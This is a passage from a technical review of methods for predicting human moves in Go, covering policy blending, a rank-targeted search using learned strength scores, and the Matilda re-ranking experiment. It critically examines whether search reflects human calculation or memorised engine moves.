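The blending method comes from Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *More Human-Like Gameplay by Blending Policies From Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*. For each legal move a, it multiplies the two policies' probabilities,

human(a)^α · self-play(a)^(1−α),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the human-trained policy.

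In the earlier example of a misread ladder, an imitation network gave three moves 45%, 40% and 15%, although the first lost a group. Suppose a self-play policy gives them 1%, 45% and 54%. With α at 0.54, the blend gives them 10%, 55% and 35%. Averaging the two policies with the same weights would leave the losing move at 25%. With multiplication, a very low probability from either policy keeps the blended probability low, which is probably why multiplying matched more human moves than averaging in Ogawa and colleagues' preliminary tests.

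The blend doesn't look ahead when it predicts a move. But the self-play policy was trained to copy the results of searches, so it already gives little probability to many moves that a search would reject.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on Fox amateurs, using a small imitation network trained on 720,000 games between players ranked 3 kyu to 6 dan. Blending raised accuracy by 0.9 points to 51.0% for 3 kyu players and by 6.0 points to 53.4% for 6 dan players. The best α fell from 0.85 to 0.54 as the players got stronger, so the best blend gave more weight to the self-play policy. An α that was off by 0.1 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

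KL-regularised search with the same imitation network gained nothing at 3 kyu and 0.8 points at 6 dan. That search relied on the network's estimates of who was winning, which were learned from amateur games, whereas the blend added a policy from a far stronger program.

Blending gained 6 points for amateurs and only 1.3 to 2 for professionals, even though strong players do more of the reading it is meant to add. The likely reason is that Ogawa and colleagues started from a much weaker imitation network. In their chess tests on players rated around 1900, blending likewise added 3.8 points to a network trained on 1% as many games as Maia, but only 1.1 points to Maia itself. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, 1.5 of the 2.2 points gained came from positions where the imitation network's own choice was a serious mistake, sometimes one that a person could easily avoid after a little thought.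 The gain from blending therefore depends on how many such mistakes the imitation network makes, as well as on how far people read.

### A search aimed at a rank

Chen and colleagues wanted a program that plays at a chosen rank and still chooses human moves. They trained a network on 495,000 Fox games, 45,000 from each of 11 rank groups between 3–5 kyu and 9 dan. The network learned a policy and a value, and also a strength score for each move, which should be higher for stronger players' moves.

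A single move reveals little about a player's rank, so the training compares averages. At each step it draws seven moves from every rank group and averages their scores. It then applies the Bradley–Terry formula, which Coulom had used for patterns. The probability that the strongest group comes first is

e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + e^β₂ + … + e^βₙ),

where β₁ is that group's average score, β₂ the next group's, and so on. The procedure removes the strongest group, calculates the same probability for the next one, and continues down the ranks. Training adjusts the network to raise the product of all these probabilities. With three groups that score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 67% and 73%, and their product is 49%. The product rises as the scores move further apart in the right order.

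The strength score identified a rank group more than 80% of the time when given 15 games from that group. An earlier kind of network, trained to classify single positions by rank, was 49% accurate with 100 games. Kuboki and colleagues later raised the 10-game accuracy from 71% to 80% by adding the likelihoods from the human model's profiles.

A search tries many moves that people hardly ever play, and a network trained only on human moves may give them almost any score. To use the score in a search, Chen and colleagues therefore added a twelfth group, ranked below all the others, by taking real positions and replacing the player's move with a random legal one. A random move is occasionally good, but averaging seven of them reduces the effect.

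The search then chooses which move to explore by the highest value of

Q + c · (P − c₁ · δ) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

This is the usual formula with one added term, c₁ · δ, where the constant c₁ sets how much δ counts. To find δ, the program averages the strength scores of the move and the continuations it has tried after that move, then takes the distance between this average and the target rank's score. It rescales these distances to run from 0 to 1 within the search. The target score is the rank's average at the same point in the game, because players of all ranks score about the same on their first few moves.

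Suppose the policy gives two moves 50% and 30%, their distances from the target are 0.9 and 0.1, and c₁ is 0.5. The first move's weight falls to 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 and the second's to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The search favours the second move unless the first turns out to have a much better chance of winning.

Chen and colleagues compared this search with an ordinary one and with the strength index, which picks a move at random, with probabilities based on each move's visit count raised to a power. For each rank, they set the power so that the strength index won about half its games against this search. The powers ranged from 0.6 for 9 dan to −1 for 3–5 kyu. All the programs used 800 visits. The table shows how often each program chose the human's move in 50 games per rank group.

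| Players | Ordinary search | Strength index | New search, no random moves in training | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dan | 53.1% | 47.0% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| 5 dan | 49.5% | 42.3% | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| 1 dan | 48.1% | 40.9% | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| 3–5 kyu | 46.9% | 36.6% | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| All 11 groups | 50.35% | 42.56% | 52.87% | 51.33% |

The new search matched human moves almost nine percentage points more often than the strength index, but only one point more often than an ordinary search with no strength adjustment. Its main achievement is that it can play more weakly while still matching human moves. The ordinary search won 92% of its games against the new search's 5 dan setting and cannot be set to play at that level.

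The comparison with the strength index is also somewhat unfair, because drawing moves at random lowers matching accuracy even when the probabilities are perfect. Some of the nine points therefore come from the randomness, and comparing likelihoods would have been fairer.

The version trained without random moves matched human moves most accurately but played very poorly. It won at most 6% of its games against the full version's 5 dan setting, whatever rank it was set to imitate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its unreliable scores for moves that people rarely play. A few such moves can lose a game while barely affecting matching accuracy.

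The full version probably does not play at the ranks it aims for. Its settings are in the right order but too close together. The 9 dan setting won 73.6% of games against the 5 dan setting, but under the conversion AlphaGo's developers used, a player just one rank stronger wins 79%. The 3–5 kyu setting won 4% against the 5 dan setting, which corresponds to a difference of about two and a half ranks instead of seven or more. That conversion is based on KGS ranks, and Fox ranks may be closer together, but they are unlikely to be that much closer. Chen and colleagues tested the settings only against one another and against the other search programs, so a 3–5 kyu player could find the weakest setting far too strong.

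The results also don't show that search improved the predictions, because they include no figure for the network's policy alone. In Hsueh and Ikeda's Fox sample, the human model matched 56.3% of 9 dan moves without search, more than any program in this table, though on different games.

### Matilda's re-ranking

Carlson designed an experiment to measure what search adds. Matilda, originally a chess program, leaves the human model unchanged and corrects its predictions afterwards.

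1. The human model, set to the players' rank or year, supplies its most probable moves, 16 for professionals and 24 for amateurs.
2. A small KataGo self-play network searches these candidates. For each one, it reports the win probability, the score lead, the points lost compared with the best candidate, the place in the search's ranking, and whether it comes first.
3. A re-ranking network with about half a million parameters looks at all the candidates together and gives each a correction r, which can be positive or negative.
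4. The program multiplies each candidate's human probability by e^r and rescales the results.

The corrections all start at zero, so before training, Matilda's predictions are identical to the human model's. The last step has the same form as Jacob and colleagues' exponential rule, with r in place of utility divided by λ. Instead of using a fixed λ, Matilda learns from game records how much weight to give the search in each position.

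Retraining on new games can improve predictions even without a search. To measure what the search itself adds, Carlson compared the re-ranking network with a second one trained on the same moves, in the same order and from the same starting weights, but without the information from KataGo.

The amateur games were played on KGS between 2005 and 2015 and provided over 200,000 training moves for each of two rank bands. For professionals, Carlson used tournament games from 2014–15 and 2025. Each period had three training games from each of about 120 players, or about 40,000 training moves. The table shows how much Matilda reduced the average loss on other moves, with 95% intervals in brackets.

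| Players | Test moves | Compared with the human model | Compared with re-ranking without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGS 5–6 dan | 19,983 | 2.66% | −0.12% (−0.26 to 0.01) |
| KGS 7 dan and above | 20,130 | 2.61% | 0.04% (−0.11 to 0.17) |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 13,158 | 2.56% | 1.82% (1.17 to 2.45) |
| Professionals, 2025 | 13,625 | 1.87% | 2.22% (1.56 to 2.91) |

Retraining accounts for the whole improvement in predicting amateurs' moves, and search adds nothing measurable. Search clearly helps predict professionals' moves, but only a little. A reduction of 2.22% means that Matilda typically gives the professional's move a probability about 3% higher than it would without search, for instance 24.8% instead of 24%. Carlson doesn't report Matilda's matching accuracy in Go, so these figures can't be converted into Hsueh and Ikeda's percentage points.

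The two columns differ on which professionals gained more. In 2025, the re-ranking network without search did slightly worse than the unmodified human model, with an average loss of about 1.452 against 1.447. Carlson writes that this network beat the human model in every group, but the table shows otherwise for 2025. Part of the 2.22% therefore makes up for harm from the retraining. Compared with the human model, Matilda improved less on the 2025 games than on the older ones.

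In chess, the same comparison gave 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and 9.6% for those rated above 3000. The human predictions there came from Maia's latest version, which was trained on few games at that level, whereas KataGo's human model has profiles for professionals. Like blending, search seems to help most where the imitation network is weakest.

### Amateurs and professionals

Carlson concludes that search helps predict professionals' moves because professionals calculate more than the human model can capture, while amateurs do not. The comparison between the two groups is weak evidence for this, because KataGo searched the professionals' positions differently from the amateurs'.

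For amateurs, the study ran a single search of 100 visits shared among all the candidates, and only about 35% of them received any visits. For professionals, it searched each of the 16 candidates separately with 150 visits, up to 2,400 per position. The re-ranking network for professionals therefore had far more information. Carlson acknowledges this and concludes only that the amateur result shows no measurable effect under these conditions.

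Amateurs at 7 dan very likely do calculate. They regularly read ladders and capturing races, and KataGo's guide recommends search for imitating players at that level. Carlson suggests that such reading may change their choice in too few positions to noticeably affect an average. This could be tested by running the search used for professionals on the amateur games.

### Calculation or memorised moves

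The two professional groups are easier to compare, since KataGo searched their positions in the same way. Search improved the predictions of professionals' moves from 2014 and 2015 by 1.82%. This improvement can't come from memorised engine moves, because those professionals had no superhuman program to learn from.

Memorisation could still contribute in 2025. The difference between the periods is 0.4 points, and the published intervals imply a margin of roughly 0.9 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 1.3 points, more than half of the 2025 effect. Carlson also had to use the human model's 2023 profile for the 2025 games. If professionals learned new moves from programs in those two years, KataGo's evaluations would help to predict them, which would look like a benefit of search.

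In the 2025 games, the improvement grew as the game went on. This is some evidence against memorisation, because openings are the easiest part of a game to memorise.

Ruling out memorisation doesn't show that the professionals calculated, however. They may have judged a move good from long experience, without reading ahead. KataGo's search also combines the network's immediate judgement of a position with the results of looking ahead, and the re-ranking network without search received neither. A third version that received KataGo's evaluations without lookahead would separate their effects. Hsueh and Ikeda's blend improved predictions with a self-play policy alone, which suggests that the immediate judgement matters.

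Carlson's main evidence for calculation is a breakdown of the 2025 moves. Carlson counts the human model's top choice as refuted if it is at least a point worse than the best candidate.

| Human model's top choice | Professional played | Moves | Reduction in loss from search | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuted | the search's top choice | 523 | 33.7% | 83% |
| refuted | another move | 2,930 | −2.2% | −27% |
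| sound | the search's top choice | 4,331 | 22.6% | 119% |
| sound | another move | 5,755 | −3.2% | −75% |

Any method that shifts probability towards KataGo's favourite move will predict better when the professional plays that move and worse when the professional doesn't. This would happen even if no professional ever read ahead, so the 33.7% doesn't show that they do.

Grouping the moves by something known before the professional plays is more informative. Positions where the human model's top choice is refuted make up about a quarter of the total and account for 83 − 27 = 56% of the gain. Search therefore helps nearly four times as much per position there than in other positions, as one would expect if professionals notice flaws that the model misses. This is the best support for Carlson's view in the Go data.

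Carlson also reports that professionals avoided the human model's top choice 63% of the time when it was refuted, compared with 38% when it was sound. Some of this difference may arise because the refuted choices come from harder positions, where the model is less sure of its prediction. Comparing these rates with the probabilities the model gave to its top choices would show how much of the difference this explains.

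The professionals avoided about 2,175 of the 3,453 refuted moves, but they played the search's choice in only 523 of those cases, about a quarter. In the rest they chose a third move. These counts are inconsistent with Carlson's claim that the professionals overwhelmingly avoided a refuted move by playing the search's choice. The professionals may still have seen the flaw when they chose a third move, since a third move can be almost as good as the best one.

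By these counts, if a program replaced every refuted top choice of the human model with the move the search rated highest, it would gain 523 matches but lose about 1,280, because professionals played the refuted move 37% of the time. Its accuracy would fall by between five and six percentage points. Even professionals often play moves that lose a point or more by KataGo's estimate, so a program that predicts their moves has to keep most of these.

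About 40,000 training moves are probably enough to learn a mild correction to a good model but far too few to memorize particular engine moves for later use. Carlson trained each network only once, so the intervals account for the choice of test players but not for random variation between training runs. The 2025 network that ended up worse than its starting point suggests that this variation could matter. Training the networks several times from different starting weights would show whether it does, and they are small enough to train on a single desktop machine.

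Overlap between training and test data seems less of a concern. Some test moves were opponents' moves in games used for training, but with those games excluded, the effect of search was still 1.70% for 2014–15 and 2.03% for 2025.

Carlson also tried to account for individual style by letting the network learn a short list of numbers for each player. This changed the loss by less than 0.15% in every group. The professionals had three games each, which may be too few to learn a style from, but the added numbers didn't help with the amateurs either, who averaged seven or eight games.
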